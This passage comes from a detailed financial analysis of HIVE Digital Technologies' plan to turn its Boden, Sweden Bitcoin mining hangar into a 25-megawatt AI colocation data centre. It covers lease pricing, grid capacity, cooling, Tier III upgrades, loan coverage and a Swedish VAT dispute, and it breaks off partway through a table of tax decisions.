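| Tenant pays for all electricity | $45 million | $45 million | $150 |
| HIVE pays for cooling and losses only | $45 million | $42 million | $140 |
| Rent includes all electricity | $45 million | $31 million | $103 |
| Tenant takes only 15 megawatts | $27 million | $27 million | $150 |
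| Half opens at once, half six months later | $34 million | $34 million | $150 |

Of these, only electricity changes whether the price is good. If the rent includes all the electricity, HIVE would be letting the space itself for about $103 per kilowatt, roughly 30% less than the average on the Cipher lease. Each cent off the price of a kilowatt-hour would add about $9 to that figure, but even at three cents it would be only $122.

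This difference can be hard to see in reported revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, Hut 8 counted $27 million of colocation revenue, "including reimbursements", from its share of a joint venture. Reimbursements are costs, such as electricity, that a landlord pays and then charges to its tenant. If HIVE bought the tenant's electricity and passed on the bill, it could report far more than $45 million a year from Boden without making any more profit.

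If HIVE leased out less space, its revenue would fall but the price per kilowatt would stay the same, and it could look for a second tenant for the rest. But the cost of the conversion would not fall in proportion, because HIVE would still need the grid connection and much of the cooling system. The same price would therefore be less profitable.

In the example above, opening in phases would cost HIVE about $11 million in the first year and nothing in the second. If the ten years ran from the opening of the first half, the total would fall from $450 million to about $439 million. A few months of phasing therefore matters far less than who pays for electricity.

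HIVE has not disclosed whether the rent includes electricity, how much capacity the tenant must take, whether the hall will open in phases or whether the rent will rise.

If the tenant pays for its own electricity, the $150 per kilowatt a month that would bring HIVE $45 million a year is in line with the 2025 American leases. If the rent includes electricity, that price is low. The first case is more likely, given how Kilic quoted the rent. There is less evidence about what a tenant would pay for 25 megawatts in northern Sweden, so an agreed rent 10% or 15% above or below $150 would not be surprising. That would put HIVE's yearly revenue between about $38 million and $52 million.

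## Converting the Boden mine into an AI data centre

A customer paying rent of $150 per kilowatt a month expects space that can keep its AI chips powered and cooled around the clock. Hangar 326, a Bitcoin mining hall with a large electricity supply, can't offer that yet. HIVE must finish buying the hall and replace most of the equipment between the grid connection and the computers.

### Buying the hangar

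Boden Municipality values the property at about SEK 105 million (roughly $11 million), or $340,000 per megawatt of power. HIVE paid a similar rate for Boden 2, a 7-megawatt data centre it bought in the same town in November 2023. HIVE Digital Technologies' *Form 40-F* (2025), an annual filing with the US securities regulator, gives the price as up to $750,000 in cash and up to $1.5 million in shares, or at most about $320,000 per megawatt. Both figures suggest a plain building with a good grid connection. Converting Hangar 326 would cost about 18 times the property's value.

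The purchase appears to be unfinished. When HIVE Digital Technologies announced the council's approval on 18 June 2026, it said the deal still had to meet "customary closing conditions". On 30 June, Evertiq's *HIVE köper datacenter i Boden* (2026), a Swedish trade-press article, still described the purchase as conditional. In August, Holmes spoke of HIVE buying the property through a separate entity, which also suggests the deal was still in progress.

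Closing affects the timetable because HIVE said it would start upgrading the building to Tier III afterwards. Until then HIVE remains a tenant.

A completed sale should appear in Sweden's national land register, which is public, because buyers of Swedish property normally have three months to apply to register their title. The register would show no change, however, if HIVE bought a company that already owned the hangar.

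### Winding down the mine

HIVE turned to Bitcoin machines after Ethereum stopped using mining in 2022. According to *Form 40-F*, the capacity of its Swedish sites rose from 915 petahashes per second in May 2024 to 1,960 a year later (a petahash is a thousand trillion guesses at Bitcoin's puzzle). That capacity would use about 36 megawatts at the efficiency HIVE expected of its machines in the summer of 2025. The two Boden data centres have 39 megawatts between them, so they were probably almost full.

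HIVE Digital Technologies then changed course, saying in a March 2026 press release, *HIVE's BUZZ HPC Expands Data Center Footprint into British Columbia*, that it was "progressively phasing down" mining at its larger Boden site. It blamed its dispute with the Swedish tax agency. Later in the release, the company said it would "begin exploring" the phase-out, which sounds like an earlier stage.

Electricity use suggests that the wind-down was already well advanced. An AI-assisted summary of HIVE's June 2026 annual report lists about 11.6 megawatts in use at the leased Boden site, just over a third of its 32 megawatts. The summary may have misread the filing, so the figure is worth checking against the original. HIVE has given no date for switching off the last machine.

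An emptier hall is easier to convert because contractors can work in one part while machines run in another, but it earns less while HIVE negotiates the lease.

### Who holds the right to the power

The grid connection is probably worth more to HIVE than the hangar. Large electricity users in Sweden need a contract with a grid company for the right to draw a certain amount of power, and another with a supplier for the electricity itself. The site's 32 megawatts depend on the grid contract.

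According to the summary of HIVE's annual report, HIVE has 32 megawatts under contract at Boden, "12 MW converted to permanent in mid-2026". If that is correct, HIVE previously had a permanent right to only 20 megawatts. A temporary right to the other 12 megawatts is enough for a mine, but not for a customer committing to ten years. With 20 megawatts and the same allowance for cooling and losses, Big Boden could supply computers with only 15.6 megawatts, which would bring in about $28 million a year instead of $45 million.

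The annual report came out on 2 June, so the conversion of the 12 megawatts may have been only a plan then. HIVE's lender would want to see the grid contract. Investors can check HIVE's next annual report for the word "permanent" or "firm".

HIVE seems to hold the right to grid power, rather than the municipal company selling the hangar. The accounts reproduced in edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) link a Swedish power agreement to two locations, Bikupa Datacenter AB and Bikupa Datacenter 2 AB, which are HIVE's Swedish subsidiaries. If one of them holds the grid contract and a separate entity buys the hangar, a lender would need security over both the contract and the building, since neither is worth much to an AI tenant without the other.

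New connections of this size are hard to get around Boden because heavy industry wants the same power. Stegra is building a steelworks outside the town that would use hydrogen instead of coal, though the company ran short of money in 2025. Making the hydrogen would take more than 700 megawatts, over 20 times Big Boden's supply. The steelmaker SSAB plans to replace its blast furnace in nearby Luleå with electric furnaces.

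This competition makes HIVE's existing connection more valuable, but it also makes idle capacity harder to justify. About 20 megawatts were unused in April and the conversion will take a long time, so the tenant has good reason to ask whether the grid company could take back any of the capacity.

### What the electricity would cost

Boden is in SE1, the northernmost of Sweden's four electricity price zones. Dams on the Lule River, which runs through the town, produce roughly a tenth of the country's electricity. The power lines to the south can't carry all of the north's surplus, so prices in SE1 are usually low. In 2024 they averaged roughly 25 öre a kilowatt-hour (2.6 US cents at the exchange rate HIVE used in June 2026), less than half the average in the far south. Prices can rise sharply in a cold or dry year, and the new steel plants would use some of the surplus.

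Electricity tax could cost as much as the electricity itself. Large data centres in Sweden paid a tax of only 0.6 öre a kilowatt-hour until July 2023, when the government ended the discount. The standard rate in 2026 is 36 öre, but businesses in the far north pay 9.6 öre less, which leaves 26.4 öre, or about 2.75 cents. At that rate, the tax on Big Boden's maximum consumption of 280,000 megawatt-hours would be $7.7 million a year.

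The wholesale price and the tax together come to a little over five cents, before any grid charges, so Kilic's illustrative five cents is reasonable for Boden but probably slightly low. The difference matters most if the rent includes electricity, because HIVE would then owe the tax too.

The price HIVE itself pays is less clear. According to the summary of its annual report, HIVE buys electricity from Vattenfall, Sweden's state-owned power company, at hourly market prices until 31 December 2026. The accounts on edgar.tools also include an additional agreement that fixes the price of the electricity used each month. HIVE could have both, since companies often buy electricity at the market price and separately fix the cost of some of what they use.

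A tenant can't tell from either arrangement what power will cost in 2028. The Vattenfall contract ends before the conversion could be complete. Holmes said the hangar came with long-term power contracts, but he may have meant that they secure the right to draw power, not a fixed price.

### Why a mining hall can't simply take AI racks

A typical air-cooled Bitcoin machine draws about 3.5 kilowatts and has its own fans. A mine is mostly shelves of these machines with cold air on one side and hot air on the other. A 32-megawatt hall could hold around 9,000 of them.

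A GB300 rack is about as wide as a kitchen cupboard and can draw as much power as 43 mining machines. Air can't carry that much heat away from such a small space at a practical speed, so most of the cooling has to be liquid. In direct-to-chip cooling, the heat leaves the building in stages:

1. Pumps push coolant through metal plates that sit on the chips.
2. The warm coolant flows to a heat exchanger, where it passes its heat to a separate loop of water without mixing with it.
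3. That second loop carries the heat to coolers outside, and the coolant returns to the chips.

The separate loops keep dirt out of the narrow channels in the plates. The outdoor part needs antifreeze or some other protection because winter temperatures in Boden can fall below −30°C.

If all 139 racks ran at their maximum of 150 kilowatts and the liquid cooling removed 85% of the heat, a typical share for this kind of system, it would have to carry away about 17.7 megawatts. Warming a litre of water by 10°C takes about 42 kilojoules, so at that temperature rise the building would need to circulate roughly 420 litres a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in about 100 minutes. Each rack would need about three litres a second.

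Air would have to remove the other 3 megawatts or so of heat from the racks, plus up to 4 megawatts from storage and network equipment. HIVE already removes far more heat than that with air, but it may not be able to reuse the mine's ventilation unchanged. Mining machines tolerate dust and changes in humidity that could damage servers, so the new hall will need better filters and controls.

Weight is probably a smaller problem. A full rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so 139 of them would weigh around 190 tonnes and put about two tonnes on each square metre of floor. That is too much for many office floors, but a hangar's ground floor can usually support it. Engineers would also need to check whether the roof can support pipes and cables above the racks.

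A mine sends and receives little data, whereas an AI customer needs fast fibre along at least two separate routes, so that damage to one cable can't cut off the whole site. The customer will also want much stronger security, because a single full rack would cost more than $6 million at the price HIVE is paying for chips in its August cloud deal.

### What Tier III adds

The tier system comes from the Uptime Institute, an American organisation that certifies data centres. HIVE calls its mines Tier I, but it uses the label loosely. The institute's definition of Tier I requires a generator and batteries, which many Bitcoin mines lack.

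Mines can earn money by switching off. HIVE said in its March release that it was the first data-centre operator in Sweden to join the national grid-balancing programme. Through such programmes, grid operators keep supply and demand equal by paying customers that can quickly change how much power they use. An AI tenant would be unlikely to let its landlord switch off its computers to balance the grid.

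A Tier III data centre needs spare power and cooling equipment so that engineers can maintain it without a shutdown. If they replace a pump, another takes over, and if they work on a power cable, the racks draw from a second one. The industry often associates the tiers with expected downtime of about 29 hours a year for Tier I and 1.6 hours for Tier III, although actual downtime depends heavily on the staff.

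Backup power is likely to be one of the largest additions. To run the whole site through a grid failure, HIVE would need eleven 3-megawatt diesel generators, plus a twelfth so that it could service one at any time. They would burn around 8,000 litres of fuel an hour at full load. The Uptime Institute requires at least 12 hours' supply, which would be almost 100,000 litres.

Generators take several seconds to start, so batteries have to supply power until then. The batteries also have to run the cooling pumps, because chips this powerful can overheat very quickly once the liquid stops moving. HIVE wouldn't necessarily need a second grid connection, since the institute treats a site's own generators as its reliable source of power.

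An unexpected fault can still stop the computers in a Tier III data centre, and preventing that would require the more expensive Tier IV. In June, HIVE said only that it would advance the site "toward Tier III infrastructure standards", which is less than a promise of certification. The Uptime Institute certifies designs and finished buildings separately, so a design certificate wouldn't prove that the finished hall works.

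The tenant may not insist on full backup power. A company that mainly trains AI models can save its progress regularly and restart after a power cut, so it might accept fewer generators in return for a lower rent or an earlier opening. A company answering users' questions would have more reason to pay for full backup.

### Whether 25 megawatts of computers will fit

HIVE's March release supports the earlier rack calculation, which showed that 10,000 chips should fit within 25 megawatts. The company expected 5 megawatts to power about 2,000 chips in British Columbia and another 7.6 megawatts to power 3,000. Both work out to about 2.5 kilowatts per chip, the same as at Boden. HIVE probably got the 10,000 figure from this rule of thumb, so the tenant's final number could differ once its engineers design the system.

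The site's implied PUE of 1.28 looks conservative for such a cold place. Meta has reported about 1.07 at its data centre in Luleå, some 35 kilometres away, and a small EU-funded experimental data centre in Boden achieved less than 1.02. Those sites relied on outside air, so they are imperfect models for a hall of liquid-cooled racks, but they show how little energy cooling can use in this climate.

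The comparison is also imperfect because operators usually report PUE as an annual average, whereas 1.28 is the most that Big Boden could reach with all 25 megawatts of computers running. HIVE has to stay within its 32 megawatts even on the hottest summer afternoon, perhaps while the batteries are recharging after a fault. A site with a peak of 1.28 could easily average 1.15.

An average of 1.15 would save about 28,000 megawatt-hours a year compared with running at 1.28 throughout. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, that would save whoever pays for the cooling power $1.4 million a year. If HIVE could also keep the peak down to 1.15, the same grid connection would support almost 28 megawatts of computers. The extra capacity would bring in about $5 million a year at the expected rent, though HIVE would first need to buy more equipment.

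The power supply therefore seems large enough for the deal, provided that HIVE has a permanent right to all of it.

Nearly all the electricity the computers use turns into heat, and HIVE is studying with Boden Municipality and RISE, Sweden's state research institute, how the town could use it. HIVE already does something similar in Canada. Liquid cooling should help, because warm water is easier to pipe to other buildings than warm air, but a district heating network would probably need heat pumps to raise the water's temperature. European Union rules require large data centres to reuse their waste heat unless they can show that it isn't practical. The study has not yet led to a customer for the heat, and nothing in HIVE's description of the $45 million suggests that it includes heat sales.

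### The earlier plan for 2,000 chips

The 2,000-chip project in Boden that HIVE announced in October 2025 seems to be separate from the current plan. Datacenter Forum and w.media both described the conversion of a Tier I data centre in the town without giving its size. HIVE's March release makes it fairly clear that the building was Boden 2, since the company said it was upgrading its 7-megawatt site to Tier III for GB300 chips and that construction was in progress. At 2.5 kilowatts each, 2,000 chips would need 5 megawatts, which fits a 7-megawatt building.

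Boden 2 had already changed purpose once. HIVE bought the building from Turis AB, a visual effects firm, and Mugglehead reported at the time that HIVE planned to fill it with Bitcoin mining machines before the 2024 "halving", when the network cut miners' rewards by half.

| | Boden 2 | Big Boden |
|---|---|---|
| Total power | 7 MW | 32 MW |
| Ownership | HIVE bought it in 2023 | purchase approved in June 2026 |
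| AI chips planned | 2,000 | up to 10,000 |
| Business | HIVE's own GPU cloud | colocation for one tenant |
| Construction | in progress in March 2026 | due to follow the purchase |

Big Boden is therefore a second project, much larger than the one HIVE announced in 2025 and with a different business model. The nine-month estimate applies to the smaller project, and Big Boden would need about five times as much cooling and backup power.

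Boden 2 is also the best available test of the nine-month estimate. The design was complete and construction was due to start in the last quarter of 2025, so a nine-month conversion would have finished between July and September 2026. In mid-August, Kilic still listed Boden 2 as a site to develop. HIVE may have slowed the work on purpose to put its money into Canadian contracts with paying customers, but it has not yet completed an AI conversion in Boden in nine months.

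### How long Big Boden could take

HIVE has not reported any construction for the AI conversion at Big Boden, and its accounts suggest that it had ordered little of the equipment by 31 March 2026. The whole company had $29.1 million of purchase commitments on that date, according to the accounts on edgar.tools. Even if all of that had been for Big Boden, it would have covered less than 15% of the conversion's cost. A low figure was to be expected almost three months before the letter of intent. A similar figure a few months after HIVE signed a lease would be more worrying.

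Some of the equipment takes longer to arrive than to install. In 2025, manufacturers often quoted a year or more for large generators and the switchgear that directs power around a site. Large transformers could take two years or longer. HIVE's main advantage is that the hangar already receives 32 megawatts, so the company may be able to keep its largest transformers. The opening date is more likely to depend on generators, switchgear, and the pumps and heat exchangers for liquid cooling, which other AI data centres also need.

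The next table shows how much the building time matters. It assumes that HIVE signs the lease at the end of January 2027, takes three months to arrange the loan and then starts work, and that full rent begins as soon as the work ends.

| Time to convert the building | Rent begins | Rent collected in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | February 2028 | $41 million |
| 12 months | May 2028 | $30 million |
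| 18 months | November 2028 | $7.5 million |

Nine months would be difficult unless HIVE had already reserved the equipment that takes longest to deliver. Twelve to eighteen months seems more realistic for a project of this size. Hut 8 expects River Bend to take a similar time, a year and a half, although that campus is much larger. On these assumptions, Boden is unlikely to bring in a full year of rent before 2029.

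HIVE could save time by ordering generators and switchgear before it signs the lease, and it may have the cash for deposits from the notes it sold in June. But it would then own equipment for a tenant that could still decide not to sign. HIVE could probably use standard generators at another site, though parts designed around the Boden building would be harder to move.

Delays will probably show in HIVE's documents before the company announces a new opening date. If HIVE closes the purchase and signs the lease but its next quarterly accounts still show low purchase commitments, it probably hasn't ordered the main equipment. A change from a particular quarter to a vaguer date, such as "calendar 2028", would be another warning. Swedish law gives the public access to most municipal documents, so anyone can ask Boden Municipality whether and when HIVE applied for a building permit.

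## Paying for the conversion

HIVE estimated in August 2026 that converting Big Boden would cost about $200 million, or $8 million per megawatt of IT load. It plans to borrow much of that and repay the loan from the rent, so a lender will care about the tenant's finances at least as much as HIVE's.

### How the estimate compares with other projects

Bitcoin miners are used to much cheaper buildings than AI data centres. In TheEnergyMag's *HIVE Signs $30M GPU Cloud Contracts to Expand Canada AI Data Center* (2026), Holmes said a Tier I mining site costs roughly $1 million per megawatt and a Tier III site costs far more.

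HIVE is also converting a smaller site in Toronto to Tier III. Basis Desk put the cost at about $35 million. The site had 7.2 megawatts when HIVE bought it in 2025, so the work would cost a little under $5 million per megawatt of total power, compared with $6.25 million per megawatt at Big Boden.

New data centres usually cost more than $8 million per megawatt of IT load. TeraWulf told investors in 2025 to expect $8 million to $10 million. Galaxy Digital, a cryptocurrency company that is turning a Texas mine into an AI data centre, borrowed $1.4 billion to cover 80% of the cost of its first 133 megawatts, which implies about $13 million per megawatt. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield put the American average for 2025 at close to $12 million. At that price Big Boden would cost $300 million.

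HIVE should spend less than the average because it already has a hall and a grid connection. But it has to spread the cost of design and spare equipment over 25 megawatts, far less than the Texas site's capacity. The estimate is plausible, but it leaves little room for unexpected costs.

It also rests on some design work. According to HIVE Digital Technologies, Kilic told investors in August that a company experienced in building Tier III data centres in Sweden had spent nine months on the project. He said it had completed a "fit test", presumably a check that the equipment fits the building. A fixed-price construction contract would be much stronger evidence, because the builder would pay for most overruns.

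### Why the loan has to wait for the lease

HIVE plans to seek project debt, which Basis Desk reported could take the form of corporate bonds, only after signing the lease.

The consultant who inspected the site for a lender was probably an engineer checking the design, budget, timetable and power supply. The visit shows that at least one lender is interested enough to investigate, but it doesn't commit anyone to lend.

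Without a lease, a lender that seized the data centre in northern Sweden could struggle to sell it for anything close to the loan, even though the conversion would add generators and cooling equipment worth far more than the $11 million property. A signed lease gives the lender a claim on years of rent from a company that is unlikely to go bankrupt. Roughly 3% of companies with a BBB credit rating, near the bottom of investment grade, have defaulted within ten years, compared with about a quarter of companies with a B rating, which is well below investment grade.

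In a typical project loan, the borrower is a separate company that owns the building, and the lender takes security over that company's property and contracts. The tenant pays its rent into an account that the lender controls. The money then goes out in a fixed order:

1. The project company pays its running costs.
2. It makes the loan payment.
3. It tops up a reserve, often six months of loan payments.
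4. HIVE receives whatever is left.

A separate company also helps to keep HIVE's other problems, such as the Swedish tax claim, away from the building.

HIVE's Canadian business gives some idea of how long it takes to get a loan. HIVE announced the Cohere contract in June 2026, Kilic toured the Merritt data centre with a lender in early August, and BUZZ HPC announced its loan in October. The loan may have come from a different lender, but four months from contract to loan is a reasonable guide. Boden could be quicker because HIVE has already done some of the preparation, but a construction loan is more complicated than one for finished chips.

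A bond raises all the money on the first day, whereas a construction loan usually pays out in stages. At 9%, a year's interest on the full $160 million would be $14.4 million, compared with about $7.2 million if HIVE drew the money evenly over the year. HIVE could earn back some of the difference by depositing the unspent money. The project's small size is another obstacle, because recent American bonds for AI data centres have exceeded $1 billion. Investors in the Nordic countries regularly buy much smaller issues, so HIVE may find it easier to sell bonds there.

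### What other companies pay to borrow

Cryptocurrency miners and their competitors have borrowed heavily against AI contracts since the autumn of 2025. The first four loans in the table are secured notes, bonds that give investors a claim on particular assets.

| Borrower and project | Date | Amount | Interest rate | Who is behind the payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Digital, Ellendale | November 2025 | $2.35 billion | 9.25% | CoreWeave, an AI cloud company rated below investment grade |
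| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner, New York | October 2025 | $3.2 billion | 7.75% | Fluidstack, with partial backing from Google |
| Cipher, Barber Lake | November 2025 | $1.4 billion | 7.125% | Fluidstack, with partial backing from Google |
| Cipher, Black Pearl, Texas | February 2026 | $2 billion | about 6% | Amazon |
| BUZZ HPC, chips for Cohere | October 2026 | $129 million | 9% | Cohere, through Bell AI Fabric |

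The rates are lower when the company behind the rent is financially stronger. Cipher's rate was about a percentage point lower with Amazon as its tenant than with Fluidstack, on debt raised three months apart. The projects differ in other ways and market interest rates change, but the pattern fits Kilic's hope that an investment-grade tenant would make Boden's debt cheaper.

The last loan is HIVE's own. It covers 80% of the cost of another project, a share known as the loan-to-cost. HIVE can't spend the money on Boden, but the loan shows what a lender recently charged the group.

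Boden's debt could be cheaper than that loan, because a building keeps its value longer than AI chips and the tenant may commit for longer than Cohere's three years. It could also be more expensive, because HIVE has to build the data centre before it collects any rent, whereas chips are bought finished. HIVE probably can't borrow at Cipher's 6%, because the project is small and its tenant may have a weaker credit rating than Amazon. A rate between 7% and 9% seems most likely.

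### Where HIVE's own share could come from

If a lender covered 80% of the cost, HIVE would have to find the other $40 million. A reserve of six months' loan payments would add about $12 million to that. Lenders usually want the owner to spend its own money first, so HIVE would bear most of the early risk.

HIVE had $208 million in cash on 30 June 2026, up from about $23 million three months earlier. That would have covered the whole conversion, but HIVE needs the money for other things. According to Basis Desk, HIVE expects to spend up to $493 million on land, chips and buildings for AI over 36 months, and had spent $145.3 million of that by November. The June balance is therefore a poor guide to how much cash HIVE has now. Its accounts for the September quarter should give a more recent figure.

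The $493 million probably doesn't include the full cost of Boden. The chips and other equipment for HIVE's two large Canadian contracts cost about $346 million, and the Toronto conversion brings the total to $381 million. That leaves $112 million for everything else, little more than half the Boden estimate. HIVE would have had good reason to leave Boden out while the lease was unsigned.

Mining could help pay for the conversion, but slowly. HIVE earned $15.2 million in the June quarter after operating and office costs. At that rate, it would take about eight months to earn $40 million and more than three years to earn $200 million. HIVE also can't raise much by selling bitcoin, since it held only 190 coins at the end of June.

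#### The 0% notes

HIVE raised about $245 million in April and June 2026 by selling exchangeable notes, which are bonds that investors can swap for shares at a set price. The notes pay no interest, which investors accept because they can profit if the shares rise far enough. At the 9% interest rate that BUZZ HPC pays, the $130 million of notes sold in June would have cost HIVE $11.7 million a year, so the right to swap is worth a lot to investors.

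If the shares do well, HIVE will issue new ones and existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company. To offset some of that, HIVE bought "capped calls", contracts that pay out as the share price rises, up to a limit. Kilic appeared to put that limit at $4.92 for the April notes and $8.53 for the June notes. If the shares do badly, investors will keep the notes and HIVE will have to repay them in cash in 2031. HIVE's shares closed at $1.81 on 9 November 2026, which makes repayment look more likely. The $245 million equals half of HIVE's stock-market value at that price.

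The June notes could legally help pay for Boden, since TheEnergyMag listed data-centre development among their uses. But Kilic said in August that both sales were to fund down payments on chips, and Holmes said the June money was "not earmarked for Sweden". HIVE's other plans would use most of it. If equipment loans cover 80% of the cost of the two Canadian clusters, HIVE would still need to find about $216 million of its $493 million budget elsewhere.

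#### New shares

HIVE also has a programme for selling new shares gradually at the market price. It had 271 million shares at the end of June, so raising $40 million at $1.81 a share would mean issuing about 22 million more, an increase of 8%. In August, when Kilic put the company's value at about $800 million, raising the same sum would have required fewer than 14 million new shares. Raising the full $200 million at $1.81 would increase the number of shares by 41%.

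Issuing shares is the safest way for the company to raise money, because it never has to repay what it raises. But it is expensive for existing shareholders, particularly when the share price is low, because the new owners share in every future profit. Competitors also try to avoid issuing shares. In its November results, Hut 8 (2026) promoted its growing "non-dilutive" funding, meaning money raised without giving up part of the company.

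#### The tenant's deposit

A customer's deposit can replace some of the owner's money. TheEnergyMag's *HIVE Signs $350M AI Cloud Deal for NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports a $35 million customer deposit for the August cluster. HIVE plans to pay $37 million upfront, about 20% of the cluster's cost, and the deposit covers nearly all of it. A deposit at Boden would help in the same way only if it were large and the lease let HIVE spend it.

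### Whether the rent can cover the loan

Lenders judge a project by its debt coverage, which is its yearly operating income divided by its yearly loan payments. A coverage of 1 means the rent covers the running costs and the loan payments with nothing left over.

The following example uses two figures from HIVE and four assumptions:

- **Building cost:** $200 million, HIVE's estimate.
- **Rent:** $45 million a year, HIVE's estimate, with no increases.
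- **Loan:** $160 million, assuming the same 80% loan-to-cost as BUZZ HPC's loan.
- **Interest:** 9%, assuming the same rate as that loan.
- **Repayment:** ten equal yearly payments, assuming the tenant commits for the full ten years.
- **Running costs:** 15%, 25% or 40% of rent, assumed.

The standard formula for a loan with equal payments gives the yearly cost:

$160 million × 0.09 ÷ (1 − 1.09⁻¹⁰) = $24.9 million

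If running costs take 25% of the rent, or $11.25 million, the operating income is $33.75 million and the coverage is 33.75 ÷ 24.9, or about 1.35. The table shows the coverage at other running costs and interest rates.

| Interest rate | Yearly loan payment | Coverage, costs at 15% | Coverage, costs at 25% | Coverage, costs at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $21.7 million | 1.76 | 1.55 | 1.24 |
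| 9% | $24.9 million | 1.53 | 1.35 | 1.08 |
| 12% | $28.3 million | 1.35 | 1.19 | 0.95 |

Lenders usually want coverage of about 1.2 to 1.4 for a data centre with a long lease and a strong tenant. The middle case at 9% falls within that range. Many loan agreements stop the owner from taking money out if coverage drops below about 1.15 or 1.2, even if the project is still making its payments.

Which column applies depends mostly on who pays for electricity. If the tenant does, HIVE's running costs are mainly staff, maintenance, insurance and security. TeraWulf has told investors to expect such costs to be about 15% of rent at its much larger sites. A small site still needs guards and engineers at all hours, so 25% is a sensible guess for Boden. But if the rent includes electricity at five cents a kilowatt-hour, the power bill alone would take almost a third of the rent. Adding 15% for everything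 else would bring coverage down to 0.97, so the rent left after costs would not cover the loan payments.

A lender wouldn't agree to that. It would lend less, sizing the loan to get the coverage it wanted. At 9% interest and a required coverage of 1.3, HIVE could borrow about $167 million if running costs took 25% of rent, but only $133 million if they took 40%. In the second case, HIVE would have to find $67 million itself instead of $40 million.

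In the middle case, HIVE would keep about $8.8 million a year before tax. That is a good return on $40 million, but it is only a fifth of the $45 million in the headlines. HIVE would keep much more after the tenth year if the tenant stayed, because the loan would be paid off.

### If the building costs more or opens late

A 20% overrun would raise the cost to $240 million. If the lender still covered 80%, the loan would grow to $192 million and the yearly payments to $29.9 million. With running costs at 25% of revenue, coverage would fall to about 1.13. Many loans would let the lender block payments to HIVE at that level. HIVE would have to put in another $8 million.

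On the same assumptions, the rent would only just cover the loan if the conversion cost $271 million, or $10.8 million per megawatt. That is less than the American average for a new data centre, so the example depends heavily on the savings from the existing hall and grid connection.

A lender might refuse to cover any of the overrun. HIVE would then have to pay the full $40 million, doubling its own contribution, or leave the building unfinished. Lenders often ask the owner to set aside money for overruns before work starts.

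Each quarter of delay would defer $11.25 million of rent. HIVE would still collect that rent eventually if the ten-year term starts when the building opens. But if it has already drawn the whole loan, it would also owe about $3.6 million in extra interest for each quarter. A six-month delay would cost about $7.2 million in interest, which is most of what HIVE could expect to keep from its first full year of rent. Any penalties in the lease would be extra.

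### If the debt is dearer

Each extra percentage point of interest would cost a little over $1 million a year. At 12%, HIVE would keep $5.4 million a year instead of $8.8 million. A lender that wanted coverage of 1.3 would also reduce the loan to about $147 million, leaving HIVE to find $53 million. If HIVE raised the extra $13 million by selling shares at $1.81, it would issue about 7 million more shares.

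HIVE could lower its yearly payments by borrowing as its competitors do. The notes in the table above run for about five years, and the companies will still owe much of the money when the notes mature. If HIVE took a five-year loan but made the payments of a ten-year one, it would still owe $97 million at the end and would need a new loan to pay that off. A loan taken out in 2027 would end in 2032, a year after the 0% notes fall due. Refinancing both so close together would be difficult if investors had lost interest in AI data centres by then.

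### If the tenant leaves early

If the tenant left after four years of payments, HIVE would still owe about $112 million on the ten-year loan. A termination fee might cover some or all of that. Without one, HIVE would need another tenant quickly. If the new tenant paid two-thirds of the original rent, or $30 million a year, and running costs stayed the same, HIVE would be about $6 million a year short of its loan payments.

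Shareholders' losses would depend on whether HIVE had guaranteed the loan. By then HIVE would have received about $35 million from the project in the middle case, almost as much as the $40 million it put in. If the lender could claim only the Boden company's assets, HIVE could hand over the building and lose little more than the profits it had hoped for. If HIVE had guaranteed the full loan, it would have to pay the $112 million itself, almost a quarter of what HIVE was worth on 9 November. It would probably have to sell shares to raise the money, after bad news from Boden had already pushed their price down.

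Lenders often compromise by having the parent company guarantee the loan only until the building is finished and the tenant starts paying. If HIVE describes the debt as "non-recourse" when announcing it, the lender can't pursue HIVE for money that the project fails to repay.

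## The Swedish tax claim against HIVE

The Swedish Tax Agency wants HIVE's two mining subsidiaries in Sweden to repay value-added tax (VAT) that they reclaimed on machines and running costs. HIVE put the claim at $84.7 million in its accounts for the quarter to June 2026. The claim is about twice the $40 million HIVE might have to contribute to the Boden conversion, so a lender will want to know whether the state could take the building or the rent to settle it.

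### How VAT works on a mining machine

Sweden's standard VAT rate is 25%. A shop that buys a chair for 1,000 kronor pays its supplier another 250 in VAT, which is called input VAT. If it sells the chair for 1,600 kronor plus 400 in VAT, it subtracts the 250 from the 400 and sends the state 150. Because businesses can deduct input VAT, the whole tax falls on the final customer.

A VAT-registered company that imports a machine declares the VAT on its own return and normally deducts the same amount there, so it owes nothing. HIVE invested $66 million in new equipment in 2021, when its subsidiary Bikupa Datacenter bought powerful graphics processors, according to Bodens kommun's *Data Center Makes AI Push in Boden* (2025). At 25%, the VAT on that equipment would be $16.5 million, and HIVE would owe all of it if it had no right to deduct it.

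Businesses can generally deduct input VAT only on purchases they use to make taxable sales. Sellers usually charge no Swedish VAT on services to companies abroad but can still deduct input VAT. A data centre with only foreign customers can therefore collect refunds for years without charging any VAT. This is legal, but it gives the agency a reason to examine what the data centre sells.

### Whether Bitcoin mining has a customer

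The Energy Mag's *Swedish Tax Scrutiny Shadows Crypto Miners’ Pivot to AI* explains that the agency's guidance treats Bitcoin mining as outside the VAT system. Nobody hires a miner, which receives new coins under the network's rules and transaction fees from people it cannot identify. The European Union's highest court used similar reasoning in 1994, when it decided that a Dutch busker owed no VAT on money from passers-by because none of them had agreed to pay for the music. A miner likewise charges no VAT on its coins, but it also can't reclaim VAT on its machines.

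HIVE says its subsidiaries sold computing power, or hashrate, to customers it can identify. Most miners join a pool, which combines their computing power and shares out the coins. Some pools pay for each unit of work whether or not they find any coins, which looks much like an ordinary service contract. A supplier's right to deduct VAT also doesn't normally depend on what its customer does with the product, so a power company that sells electricity to a Bitcoin mine can still reclaim VAT on its own equipment.

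The accounts on edgar.tools list HIVE's evidence, which includes EU guidelines, a ruling from the Swedish Council for Advance Tax Rulings, a report by a computer forensics expert and an opinion from a Swedish professor of VAT law. HIVE also argues that the agency has the burden of proof and has not met it.

The best reply to HIVE is that a contract can't change what the machines do. Otherwise, any miner could recover its VAT by setting up an extra company, so that one company owned the machines and sold their output to the other. Tax officials can therefore look beyond the contract at who controlled the equipment and what it was doing. Two Swedish courts have sided with the agency, so HIVE's argument now looks weaker, although it is not frivolous.

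### The decisions and appeals

The agency issued at least 19 decisions to Bikupa Datacenter AB and Bikupa Datacenter 2 AB between December 2022 and March 2026. The 2023 amount in the table comes from The Energy Mag's *Sweden Demands $90M from Crypto Miners in Allegedly Evaded Tax* (2024), and the kronor figure is approximate.

| Date | What happened | Amount in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 and February 2023 | The agency sent each company its first decision | |
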